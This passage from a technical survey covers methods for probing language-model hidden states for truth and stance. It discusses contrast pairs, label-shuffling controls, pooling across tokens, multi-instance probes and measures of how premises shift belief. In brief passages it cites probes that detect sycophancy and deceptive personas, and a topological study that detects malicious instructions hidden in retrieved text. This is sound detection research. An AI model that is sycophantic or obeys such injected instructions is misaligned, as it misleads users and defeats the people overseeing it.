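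Their interventions fit this account in the smaller model, LLaMA-2-13B. Pushing false Spanish sentences along the mean difference computed from city sentences scored 0.77, on a scale where 1 means the model treats them as true. Pushing them along the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

### Why a few dozen pairs always separate

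Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but studies often use only dozens of pairs. With 40 pairs and 4,096 entries, logistic regression fits 4,096 parameters to only 40 difference vectors. Unless some of these vectors are linear combinations of others, some $\theta$ satisfies $\theta\cdot d_i = 1$ exactly for all 40. This remains true if the experimenter reverses any of the labels, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the hidden states represent epistemic stance. Even with about 16,400 points in 8,192 dimensions, a random labelling has a 50% chance of being perfectly separable if the points have no special alignment.

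The mean difference involves no search, yet it has the same problem. Suppose the label has no effect, and every difference vector consists of 4,096 independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1. Each vector makes up one fortieth of the average, so its projection onto that average contains a piece of itself:

$$d_i\cdot\bar d = \frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{40} + \frac{1}{40}\sum_{j\neq i} d_i\cdot d_j$$

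The first term is about 102. The second is random, with a standard deviation of about 10. All 40 differences will therefore seem to share a direction even though no shared direction exists. A new difference vector lacks the first term, so its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. Actual hidden states vary along fewer independent dimensions, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

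Jalal-Kamali trained a probe on Llama's hidden states, which had 8,192 entries each, for 100 prompts to predict whether the model would answer a request or reply with clarifying questions. Jalal-Kamali scored the probe only on prompts left out of training and used a further split within the training data to set the penalty on long vectors. The whole procedure was then repeated 200 times at each layer with shuffled labels. With the real labels, accuracy averaged over the two classes peaked at 0.866, and from layer 16 onwards it was higher than in every shuffled run.

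For contrast pairs, shuffling means swapping the two labels in randomly chosen pairs, as Vicidomini did. Both prompts of a pair must stay in the same part of the train/test split, or the probe can recognise the premise. If the experimenter picks the best of 32 layers for the real labels, each shuffled run should also pick its best layer, so that every score compared is the best of 32.

A direction can pass these tests and still be unstable. When Jalal-Kamali fitted directions to two separate halves of the prompts, the two mean-difference directions had a cosine of 0.82. The two directions from ridge regression, which penalises long vectors, had a cosine of only 0.29, although they separated new prompts about as well as the mean-difference directions did. Stability across halves matters more than a small gain in accuracy when the aim is to study the direction itself.

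Shuffling also doesn't test whether differences in wording explain the probe's accuracy. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a second control, the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the two sets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) builds such a classifier from strings of three to five characters. On contrast pairs, it will score 100% just by detecting the "in" of "incorrect". No probe can beat that, so high accuracy on held-out pairs shows only that some trace of the label reaches the decision token in a similar form for different premises.

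Token position alone can reveal the label in models that split "incorrect" into two tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem by shuffling labels only among states at the same position and subtracting the score on shuffled labels from the score on true labels. This method works for contrast pairs if the premises vary in length, so that both labels occur at each position.

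The layer with the highest accuracy isn't always the best one to study. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, accuracy levelled off between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. Jalal-Kamali extracted the direction from layer 40, so half the network could still respond to an intervention. A late layer with the same accuracy would have been a worse choice, because late states increasingly encode the answer.

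### How much of the difference is already the answer

Lin (2026), in *PACT*, trains models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single token, and the log-odds formula for the New York verdict applies to such answers too. Let $w = w_c - w_i$, the output vector for "correct" minus the one for "incorrect". Subtracting the formula for one prompt of a contrast pair from that for the other gives, for normalised states after the last layer,

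$$w\cdot d_i = \log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})}\bigg|_{\text{called correct}} - \log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})}\bigg|_{\text{called incorrect}}$$

Lin uses a quantity of this form as a training target because any general leaning towards one answer cancels out of it. But it complicates the study of stance, because whenever the label moves the verdict towards "correct", the difference vector must have a positive projection onto $w$. In late layers, a "stance direction" may therefore be little more than $w$, in which case the experimenter could learn as much from the model's answer.

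The share of the average difference that lies along $w$ is its squared cosine:

$$f = \frac{(\bar d\cdot w)^2}{\lVert\bar d\rVert^2\,\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

In the three-pair example, suppose $w$ = (0, 0, 2). Then $f$ = 64/100, so 64% of the squared length of (3, 0, 4) points towards the answer. Removing that part leaves (3, 0, 0). The new pair's difference, (2, 1, 1), still has a positive projection onto what remains. An experimenter can run the same test on real held-out pairs, and any separation that survives must come from something other than a direct push towards that pair of answer words. (The final normalisation multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which should go into $w$ first.)

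One pair of answer words may be too few. Ahmad and colleagues average over up to five written forms of each answer, such as "true", "True" and "TRUE", and define the verdict margin as the mean logit (a token's score before conversion into a probability) of one set minus that of the other. Related words also matter. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared a direction for incorrectness with the output vectors of a Gemma model. One end of the direction favoured "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other favoured "yup", "agreed" and "yes". Removing only "correct" and "incorrect" from such a direction would leave much of its answer vocabulary in place.

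Tuomi takes the dot product of the difference vector with every token's output vector and lists the highest and lowest tokens. At the final word of "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is", the list has cities at one end and currencies at the other, which are the model's predictions for the next word. One token earlier, at "Japan", the model predicts "is" for both prompts, so that prediction cancels and the list shows words about places and money. Contrast pairs at the decision token resemble the first case whenever the label changes the verdict, because the model's predictions then differ between the two prompts.

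Some tokens will rank highly by chance. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and states with $D$ entries, Tuomi treats an overlap as notable only if it exceeds

$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{D + 2\ln(2V)}$$

The overlap threshold for Phi-2 is 0.89%, which allows for picking the best of many tokens. At layer 5, "fried" came first in the list for hot dog minus cold dog, but its overlap was only 0.6%. For an answer vector chosen in advance, the overlap expected by chance is roughly $1/D$, or 0.04% in Phi-2.

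Small overlaps in the middle layers are hard to interpret. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), hidden states share a coordinate system with the output vectors only very late in the network. Using a single pair of prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Tuomi found no food word above rank 60 at the token "dog". A linear probe at the same token still classified the hot dog as food with a probability of 1.00. So a middle-layer direction with little overlap might still encode the coming verdict, in a form that later layers translate into words.

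Large overlaps can also mislead, because the prompt template can raise them. *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (2026) projected hidden states onto lists of words for truth and falsity, using prompts in which one source contradicted another. The weight on falsity words rose sharply, but it was still 2.4 to 3.5 orders of magnitude above the weight for plain factual prompts when the second source agreed and the template stayed the same. Disagreement added only about one more order of magnitude. Contrast pairs share a template, so they avoid most of this problem, but not the effect of the word "incorrect".

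A vector's resemblance to the word "true" does not show whether it helps produce that answer. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of statements that differed in one attribute and keeping the pairs each model judged correctly. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict margin. In Llama-3-8B, it was a single neuron in layer 18, which raises the scores of "true" and "yes" and lowers the score of "false".

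The outputs of other neurons also corresponded to recognisable words for truth or falsity, but these neurons had no effect on the verdict or worked against it. Ahmad and colleagues then weakened the signal from the main neurons in steps. Of 81 later components, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the weakening, and 52 of these opposed the main signal. One component in Gemma-2-9B went from lowering the margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9.

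Their method also bears on how to remove a direction. They place every replacement value $v$ on a scale they call the dose, where $a$ is the original value and $a'$ is the value for the partner prompt:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2\left(\frac{a+a'}{2} - v\right)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the value unchanged, 0 puts it midway between the two prompts, and −1 gives it the partner's value. The scale was applied to single neurons, but it also works for projections. The new pair in the three-entry example had projections of 4.4 and 2.4, so its neutral value is 3.4. Setting the first projection to zero, a common way to "delete" a direction, is a dose of −3.4, which pushes the prompt well past its "incorrect" partner instead of making it neutral.

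The overlap with the answer can be incomplete, because a model can represent a truth value and make little use of it. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on negated statements. In the base version of OLMo 2 7B, which was trained only to predict text, a probe separated true from false statements perfectly. The model's own answers barely separated them, scoring 0.80 on a scale that reached 4.54. Another base model, Apertus, ranked the statements in reverse. The statements had no labelled premise, but the results show that a probe can find more than the output vectors reveal. Whether the same holds for a difference vector must be measured in each model, and instructions that reverse the required answer test this more directly than the overlap does.

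## Methods that read the whole sequence instead

An experimenter who reads only the decision token ignores every other hidden state in the prompt, including some that matter. In the patching experiment by Marks and Tegmark, LLaMA-2-13B stored information about a statement at its closing full stop, several tokens before the answer. Whole-sequence methods combine hidden states from many positions, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess where the information is. However, most of those positions may contain nothing of interest.

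### Six ways to combine hidden states

Let $h_1, \dots, h_T$ be the hidden states after one layer for a prompt of $T$ tokens.

| Method | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Mean pooling | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i h_i$ |
| Max pooling | for each entry $j$ of the vector, the largest value $\max_i h_i[j]$ |
| Attention pooling | $\sum_i a_i h_i$, where $a_i = e^{q\cdot h_i}/\sum_j e^{q\cdot h_j}$ and $q$ is learned |
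| Multiple-instance learning | $\max_i(\theta\cdot h_i + b)$, where training uses one label per prompt |
| Layer path | the changes $h_i^{l+1} - h_i^l$ at every position and layer, in order |
| Topological summary | the distances at which the points $h_1, \dots, h_T$ merge into clusters and form loops |

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that averaging dilutes a signal present in only a few tokens. Taking the maximum preserves such a signal but is more sensitive to outliers. Attention pooling can learn to put most of its weight on informative positions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such weights to detect sycophancy. It also scores each token separately in two texts that differ only in whether the system persona is deceptive or honest, so any difference in score at a shared word comes from context.

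Multiple-instance learning treats the prompt as a bag of tokens. A bag is positive if it contains at least one positive token and negative otherwise. The experimenter labels only the bags, so the positive tokens have to be identified during training.

### What subtraction does to a pooled state

Suppose the two prompts of a contrast pair have $T$ tokens each and the label is at position $p$. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between their hidden states at position $i$. Because attention is causal, $\delta_i$ is exactly zero for every $i < p$. The difference between the two mean-pooled states is therefore

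$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\delta_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=p}^{T}\delta_i$$

If $k$ of the $T$ positions carry the same signal $s$ and the rest carry none, the mean is $\frac{k}{T}s$. For example, suppose the label is the 41st token of a 60-token prompt. The first 40 positions come before the label, so they contribute nothing. If the label, the full stop after it and the decision token each differ by 3.0 along some direction, and the other positions don't differ, the pooled states differ by 3 × 3.0/60 = 0.15, one twentieth of the difference at the decision token alone.

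In the extreme case, the two texts in a pair differ only in their last token, which is "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. The pooled difference is then the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens.

Shrinkage alone does little harm, because a linear probe can multiply its weights by 20 to compensate. The harm depends mainly on how much noise the pooling adds. Suppose each of the 20 positions from the label onwards also has independent noise along the direction, with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled noise then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}/60$, or about 0.075.

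| Positions carrying the signal | Pooled signal | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 13.4 |

At the decision token alone, the ratio is 3.0. Pooling therefore gives a higher ratio when more than $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, of the 20 positions carry the signal. In real models, attention copies information between positions, so the noise at different positions is correlated and averaging removes less of it.

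The 40 shared positions don't affect this ratio, because they shrink signal and noise equally. They do matter when a probe scores single prompts, because they then contribute the topic of the premise, which varies between pairs and is unrelated to the label. With the same three informative positions, a 30-token prompt has twice the pooled signal of a 60-token one, so short prompts have more influence on an average direction.

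The other methods respond differently to the shared positions:

- **Max pooling.** An entry of the pooled difference is zero whenever a shared position holds the largest value in both prompts. If every position were equally likely to hold it, this would happen for between half and two thirds of the entries in the 60-token example.
- **Attention pooling.** The weights must sum to one. If "incorrect" attracts more weight than "correct", the shared positions receive less weight in one prompt than in the other, and their content no longer cancels. Using the same weights for both prompts avoids this.
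- **Multiple-instance learning.** Here the shared positions help. If "correct" prompts are the positive bags, every token of an "incorrect" prompt is a negative example, including 40 whose hidden states also occur in its partner. Training therefore has to look for the signal at or after the label.

### What a single position can miss

Reading only the decision token has the opposite weakness, since information stored elsewhere may never reach that token in a usable form. Information that does reach it competes with information about the coming answer. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites work by Orgad and others that found information about truthfulness concentrated in specific tokens, which may not include the last one.

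Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured where in a prompt a model's decision to refuse becomes readable. They gave harmful and harmless requests to four models that write out their reasoning before answering, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained probes at 20 evenly spaced positions in each prompt to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The probes performed poorly through most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. At the first token of the written reasoning, they predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, although the identity of that token predicted almost nothing.

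These probes read the final layer, where a state in the middle of a prompt mostly helps predict the prompt's next word. Probes on a lower layer might detect the signal earlier in the prompt. The result also concerns refusal rather than truth, but it fits the worry about the decision token, since the model's coming decision became readable at the end of the prompt.

Dilution can help an experimenter separate stance from answer. Suppose the coming verdict contributes 6 to the difference, but only at the decision token, while the stated truth of the premise contributes 3 at each of the 20 positions from the label onwards. At the decision token, the verdict contributes twice as much as stated truth. In the difference mean-pooled over 60 positions, the verdict contributes 6/60 = 0.1 and stated truth contributes (20 × 3)/60 = 1. The experimenter could therefore have a reason to pool even when pooling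 lowers accuracy.

### Treating a statement as a bag of tokens

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, make the fullest case against reading only the last token. They criticise three assumptions behind earlier truth probes:

- **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis.** This leaves no place for a statement that the model has no basis for judging.
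- **Human labels match what the model has learned.** A map shows that Bissau is not in Congo, but a model may never have encountered Bissau in training. Probe scores also aren't calibrated, so a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is poor.
- **The last token carries the whole signal.** In "Boston is in the US.", this would mean that the full stop preserves everything the model computed at the name of the country.

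For stated truth, contrast pairs avoid the problem with human labels because the experimenter writes the label into the prompt, but they don't avoid the other two problems. Subtracting the "incorrect" state from the "correct" one gives a single vector, and we can't tell from that vector whether the signal for truth is stronger or the signal for falsehood is weaker.

Their alternative is a probe called sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It consists of three linear classifiers, one each for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither. Training the classifier for true statements takes three stages:

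1. Fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that makes the gap between two classes as wide as possible. Every token of a statement that isn't true should score −1 or less. For a true statement, only the average over its tokens is constrained.
2. Score all tokens of the true statements. Keep as positive only those that score in a chosen top fraction and also lie where the statement's truth is settled. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", that part is "Latvia."
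3. Discard the grouping into statements and train an ordinary support vector machine on the relabelled tokens.

Dilution appears in the first stage. If one token in a bag of size $|B|$ is positive and the others are negative, the average label is

$$\frac{1 - (|B|-1)}{|B|} = \frac{2-|B|}{|B|}$$

For a 60-token bag this is −0.967, barely above the −1 required of negative tokens. The second stage makes up for this weak constraint, partly by using information from the experimenter about where to look. In a contrast pair, the equivalent would be the position of the label.

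A further step converts the scores into a set of possible labels that contains the right one at least 90% of the time on average. The probe abstains if this set is empty or contains more than one label.

The experiments covered 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The 22,655 statements, with and without "not", were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Those that were neither true nor false used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing.

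They compared sAwMIL with last-token probes, including a mean-difference probe adjusted for how the states vary within each class. That probe was trained only on true and false statements, so it could mark a statement as neither only by abstaining. In Llama-3-8B it separated true from false city statements well, but it confidently classified most of the invented ones as true or false. When applied to every token, it even classified words such as "the" and "of" as true or false. In one example, it correctly scored a statement as false at the full stop (0.39), then as true at a question mark later in the text (0.95).

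A probe trained only on final tokens can be expected to do poorly on other tokens. The comparison also changes the classifier and the number of classes, not just the tokens. A fairer comparison is with a three-class support vector machine trained on the last token, which sAwMIL outscored in 46 of 48 combinations of model and subject. The two scored similarly on the subject used for training, but sAwMIL transferred better to other subjects.

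Abstention may account for part of that lead, because sAwMIL could abstain and the other method could not. sAwMIL's average transfer scores were 0.82 when trained on cities, 0.88 on medicines and 0.86 on words, excluding the statements on which it abstained. With every statement counted, the scores were 0.63, 0.76 and 0.81.

The intervention results are more mixed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed the hidden state just before the deciding word, such as "Latvia", along each probe's direction. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random one. The standardised effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL, 0.155 for the mean difference, and 0.411 for the last-token method of Bürger and colleagues, which models "not" explicitly. The last-token method therefore found a direction that influences the output without training on the whole sentence, although it classified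 and transferred less well.

The results are also evidence against a single axis for true and false. sAwMIL's directions for the two spanned an effective 1.93 dimensions out of a possible 2, whereas exact opposites would span only 1.

### Relabelling invented statements as true

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, tests how firmly such a probe separates true statements from all others. It covers sixteen models and the same three subjects, and adds statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean."

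The procedure, called P-StaT, first trains sAwMIL to separate true statements from all others. It then relabels one of the other groups as true, retrains the probe, and counts the held-out true statements that change from "true" to "not true". Dies and colleagues call these changes retractions. As a control, they relabelled random vectors with the same overall distribution as the hidden states.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
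|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Fictional statements | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The percentages are shares of all held-out true statements, including those that the original probe had misclassified. For words, the original probes classified 6,915 statements as true across the sixteen models, and retraining reversed 3,233 (47%) of those classifications. For cities, invented statements had hardly more effect than random vectors.

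Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content destabilises a model's beliefs more than familiar fiction does. But the model did not change between the two rounds of probe training, so the retractions show only that true and invented statements have similar hidden states, especially for words. The word data also contained about 3,500 invented statements and 2,500 true ones, which may have given the relabelled group an unusually large influence.

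A second version of the test did change the hidden states. It placed 100 invented or fictional statements in the prompt and then asked whether a true statement was correct. Invented statements led to retractions for 36.3% of true statements about cities, 27.1% about medicines and 21.4% about words. Fictional statements had a smaller effect, at 26.1%, 24.6% and 18.4%. No condition used 100 ordinary true statements, so some of the effect could come from the long preamble alone.

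### Following a state through the layers

A probe at one layer uses the hidden state at that layer but not the changes that produced it. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) take the change from each layer to the next, $h_i^{l+1} - h_i^l$, at every token and feed these changes to an LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Subtracting neighbouring layers is meant to remove stable information, such as the identity of a word, and leave what each layer added.

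For a contrast pair, let $\delta^l$ be the difference between the two hidden states at the decision token after layer $l$. The two paths then differ at each step by $\delta^{l+1} - \delta^l$. Both prompts end in the same token, so $\delta^0 = 0$, and summing these differences up to layer $l$ recovers $\delta^l$. The path at this position therefore adds no information to the difference vectors from all layers, but it separates each layer's contribution.

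Damirchi and colleagues trained their method to judge supplied answers to questions, then tested it on other question sets. These are average accuracies on the unfamiliar sets for Llama-3.1-8B, after training on either of two collections of school science questions:

| What the classifier reads | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| One state, middle layer (linear probe) | 70.5% | 71.0% |
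| Path across all tokens, middle layer only | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Path across all layers, final token only | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Path across all tokens and layers | 79.3% | 76.3% |

Adding the other tokens to the final token's path gained 5.6 points in one case and 0.2 in the other. Order also mattered. A network that received the same changes but averaged its outputs over all steps reached 73.2% and 72.8%.

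*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) found that subtracting layers discards useful information. A question counts as correct only if the right answer scores higher than every wrong one. On ARC-Challenge itself, a linear probe at one layer succeeded on 68.6% of questions and the path method on 62.2%. On unfamiliar questions, the path method did better than the probe for five of six training sets. Restoring some information about the states themselves improved the average for all six. The paper also shows that supporting and contradicting contexts move otherwise matched statements to different regions of a two-dimensional plot. This is close to a contrast pair, but the plot doesn't measure how reliable the separation is.

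*TRACE* (2026) includes a question with a false premise, an astrological stereotype that the correct answer rejects. In all 15 models, support for the rejection appeared at an earlier layer, but the final layer favoured a false answer. This is a single question that every model failed, so it shows that the pattern can occur but not how often.

### The shape of a cloud of states

Persistent homology describes how a set of points is arranged at different scales. The method connects every two points closer than a distance $\varepsilon$, increases $\varepsilon$ from zero, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. Each cluster or loop becomes a bar spanning the distances at which it exists, and the collection of bars is called a barcode. For points at 0, 1 and 4 on a line, one cluster bar ends at 1, another ends at 3, and the last never ends.

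Moving all three points by 5 leaves the barcode unchanged, because the barcode depends only on the distances between points. This is a serious limitation for studying stance. If calling premises correct instead of incorrect shifted every decision-token state by the same vector, the "correct" and "incorrect" clouds would have identical barcodes. Persistent homology would miss this shift, which the mean-difference direction is designed to find. It could detect only changes in the distances between states.

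The method again has to account for shared positions when it is applied to the tokens of a single prompt. In the 60-token example, 780 of the 1,770 distances between tokens are the same in both prompts.

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, analysed clouds of last-token states from many prompts, some with malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text. Across six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the clouds from normal prompts contained many small loops, while those from malicious prompts contained fewer loops, which formed later and lasted longer. Classifiers based on barcodes from Mistral 7B made no errors at any of five layers. A logistic regression on individual states scored 87% at the first layer and at least 99.5% at the other four. The two tasks differ in difficulty because each barcode summarised 4,096 prompts, while the logistic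 regression classified prompts one at a time. Fay and colleagues present their method as a way to describe how the groups differ, complementing linear probes.

### Last-token and pooled probes on the same data

Several studies compare the two approaches directly. One of them, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), tested mean-difference probes for compliance in 20 domains.

| Study | Property | Result |
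|---|---|---|
| *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* | compliance | AUC of 0.952 for the last token, 0.885 for max pooling, 0.853 for mean pooling |
| *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* | truthfulness and sentiment | last token better than max pooling for both properties in all three models |
| *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* | correct answers | pooling all answer tokens 0.9 points worse than the last token |
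| *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* | environmental, social and governance content | last token best for environmental content, max pooling best for the other two |
| Damirchi and colleagues | correct answers | all tokens 0.2 to 5.6 points better than the final token |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | true, false or neither | sAwMIL better than a last-token classifier in 46 of 48 cases |

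Simple pooling usually does worse than the last token, but methods that learn which tokens or steps matter can do better. The compliance results fit the dilution calculation, since leaving the request out and averaging over the response tokens alone raised the AUC from 0.853 to 0.932. The design of the truthfulness and sentiment comparison favours the last token, because its directions came from last-token states.

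None of these comparisons uses contrast pairs that differ in whether a premise is labeled true or false. For such pairs, the result would depend on how many positions after the label carry the signal. An experimenter could measure this by fitting a separate direction at each position.

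## What happens to a conclusion when its premise is called false

Labeling a premise as correct or incorrect should also affect whether a model treats the conclusion as true. If the New York prompt labels "December is a winter month" as incorrect, a model that treats the premise as false should be less likely to answer "December". Schouten and colleagues measured how strongly a model treats a conclusion as true, and how that changes when the prompt labels the premise "correct", labels it "incorrect" or leaves it out.

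### Prior, conditional and marginal belief

Let Q be the premise that December falls in New York's winter, and H the conclusion that "December" correctly answers the question about the shortest days. A model could assign H at least three different probabilities:

- **Prior belief**, $P(h)$, rests on training alone and ignores the premise.
- **Conditional belief** accepts the label. It equals $P(h \mid q)$ if the prompt affirms the premise and $P(h \mid \neg q)$ if the prompt denies it.
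- **Marginal belief** uses the premise but ignores the label, weighting the two conditional values by the model's own confidence in the premise: $P(h \mid q)P(q) + P(h \mid \neg q)P(\neg q)$.

Suppose a model gives a conclusion $h$ a probability of 0.60 without any premise and is 95% confident in the premise $q$, that December is a winter month. If $P(h \mid q)$ is 0.90 and $P(h \mid \neg q)$ is 0.30, the marginal probability of $h$ is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.87.

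| Kind of belief | No premise | Premise affirmed | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Conditional | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Marginal | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Changing "correct" to "incorrect" therefore matters only for conditional belief. For a perfectly consistent reasoner, the marginal value would equal the prior, by the law of total probability. A language model's marginal value can differ from its prior, because the model may not use what it learned about New York's seasons until the prompt mentions them.

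### The prompts and the probes

The prompts come from two datasets, SNLI and EntailmentBank. SNLI contains pairs of sentences about pictures, such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". The model isn't given the pictures, so it has little basis for a prior. EntailmentBank, the source of the New York premises, covers school science, and the model may have learned many of its facts in training. EntailmentBank has no contradictions, so Schouten and colleagues made some by pairing the premises with wrong answers, such as "June" for New York.

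Most sample science prompts have two premises, and some have three. The "denied" version denies all of them. For example, one prompt asks why fog reduces visibility, denies that fog is made of water droplets and that light-scattering droplets reduce visibility, and then proposes an answer.

Besides affirmed, denied and missing premises, there are two controls. One uses an unrelated premise. The other replaces the letters at random, so that "Fog is made of water droplets" becomes "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk".

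Every prompt ends with a supplied verdict on the conclusion, "correct" in one copy and "incorrect" in the other, and the probes read the hidden state at that answer token. If $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the two states, the probability assigned to the conclusion is

$$p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + p(x^+) - p(x^-)\right]$$

Scores of 0.9 for "correct" and 0.2 for "incorrect" give 0.85. The subtraction also removes most of any effect that the premise's label has on both copies equally.

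Schouten and colleagues compared four ways of finding a direction.

| Probe | Uses true/false labels | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) | no | scores for the two verdicts that add up to one |
| Contrast Consistent Reflection (CCR) | no | a plane in which the two verdicts' states are mirror images |
| Mass-mean probe | yes | the mean-difference direction between true and false verdicts |
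| Logistic regression | yes | a direction that classifies the differences between the two verdicts' states |

CCS minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - p(x_i^+) - p(x_i^-)\right]^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

A probe that always outputs 0.5 satisfies the first term. The second term penalises that solution because it is zero only when one of the two scores is zero. The paper introduces CCR, a variant of CCS, because CCS often settles on different directions from different random starting points. After 1,000 training steps, CCR probes from 30 starting points had identical accuracy at each layer tested, while the accuracy of CCS probes still varied.

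Every probe was trained once on prompts without premises and once on prompts with affirmed premises. Neither training set contained denied premises, so the probes can't have learned how to handle them from examples. The models were Llama 2 7B and 13B, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning.

### The premise effect and four error scores

The premise effect is the change that an affirmed premise makes to the conclusion:

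$$PE = p(h; q^+) - p(h)$$

The premise effect should be positive if the premise entails the conclusion and negative if the premise contradicts it. Four error scores divide other changes by the premise effect, so that probes with different sensitivities can be compared.

| Score | What should happen | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | a scrambled premise changes nothing | size of the change it causes, divided by the size of PE |
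| E2 | an unrelated premise changes nothing | size of the change it causes, divided by the size of PE |
| E3 | a denied premise gives no support | change from no premise to denied premise, divided by PE, with negative results set to zero |
| E4 | the label makes no difference | size of the gap between affirmed and denied, divided by the size of PE |

E3 penalises departures from conditional belief, and E4 penalises departures from marginal belief. In the invented example, conditional belief has a premise effect of 0.30, an E3 of 0 and an E4 of 0.60/0.30 = 2. Marginal belief has a premise effect of 0.27, an E3 of 1 and an E4 of 0. Prior belief has a premise effect of zero, so none of the scores is defined for it.

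The two scores add up to at least 1, and to exactly 1 if the denied value lies between the affirmed and no-premise values. For an entailed conclusion, if the denied value is below the no-premise value, E3 is 0 and E4 exceeds 1. This is acceptable because losing a reason can lower a probability. If the denied premise supports the conclusion more than the affirmed premise does, both scores are positive, and neither kind of belief can justify that result.

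### The results for Llama 2 7B

These are the average probabilities for logistic regression at its most accurate layer. The last row for each dataset uses the model's own output probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" instead of a probe. Accuracy is measured on prompts with affirmed premises.

| Data and method | Accuracy | Entailed, affirmed | Entailed, denied | No premise | Contradicted, denied | Contradicted, affirmed |
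|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, trained with premises (layer 18) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Science, trained without premises (layer 16) | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Science, model's own output | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pictures, trained with premises (layer 16) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Pictures, trained without premises (layer 13) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
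| Pictures, model's own output | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

For the science questions, the scores from the probe in the first row depend on whether the premises are labeled true or false. When the premises are labeled true, the probe scores entailed answers 0.82 higher than contradicted ones. Labeling them false cuts this gap to 0.20. If the probe measured marginal belief, the label would not change the gap.

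The average probability of the conclusion is 0.50 with no premise and 0.60 with a denied premise, but these averages may not be comparable, because the first appears to combine right and wrong answers. Without a premise, a model with some scientific knowledge would give right answers a probability above 0.50 and wrong answers a probability below it. If right answers started at 0.70, a fall to 0.60 would look like a rise from 0.50.

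The error scores avoid this problem because they compare each item with its own no-premise value.

| Data and training | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Science, without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Pictures, with premises | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Pictures, without premises | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |

For the first row, the average probabilities would imply an E3 of 0.10/0.42 = 0.24 and an E4 of 0.32/0.42 = 0.76, but the reported values are 0.08 and 1.16. Schouten and colleagues computed the scores item by item and averaged them after trimming extreme values, so the average probabilities are not enough to recover them. An E4 above 1 with an E3 near 0 suggests that denying the premise usually lowered the probability of a right answer below its starting value, as conditional belief allows.

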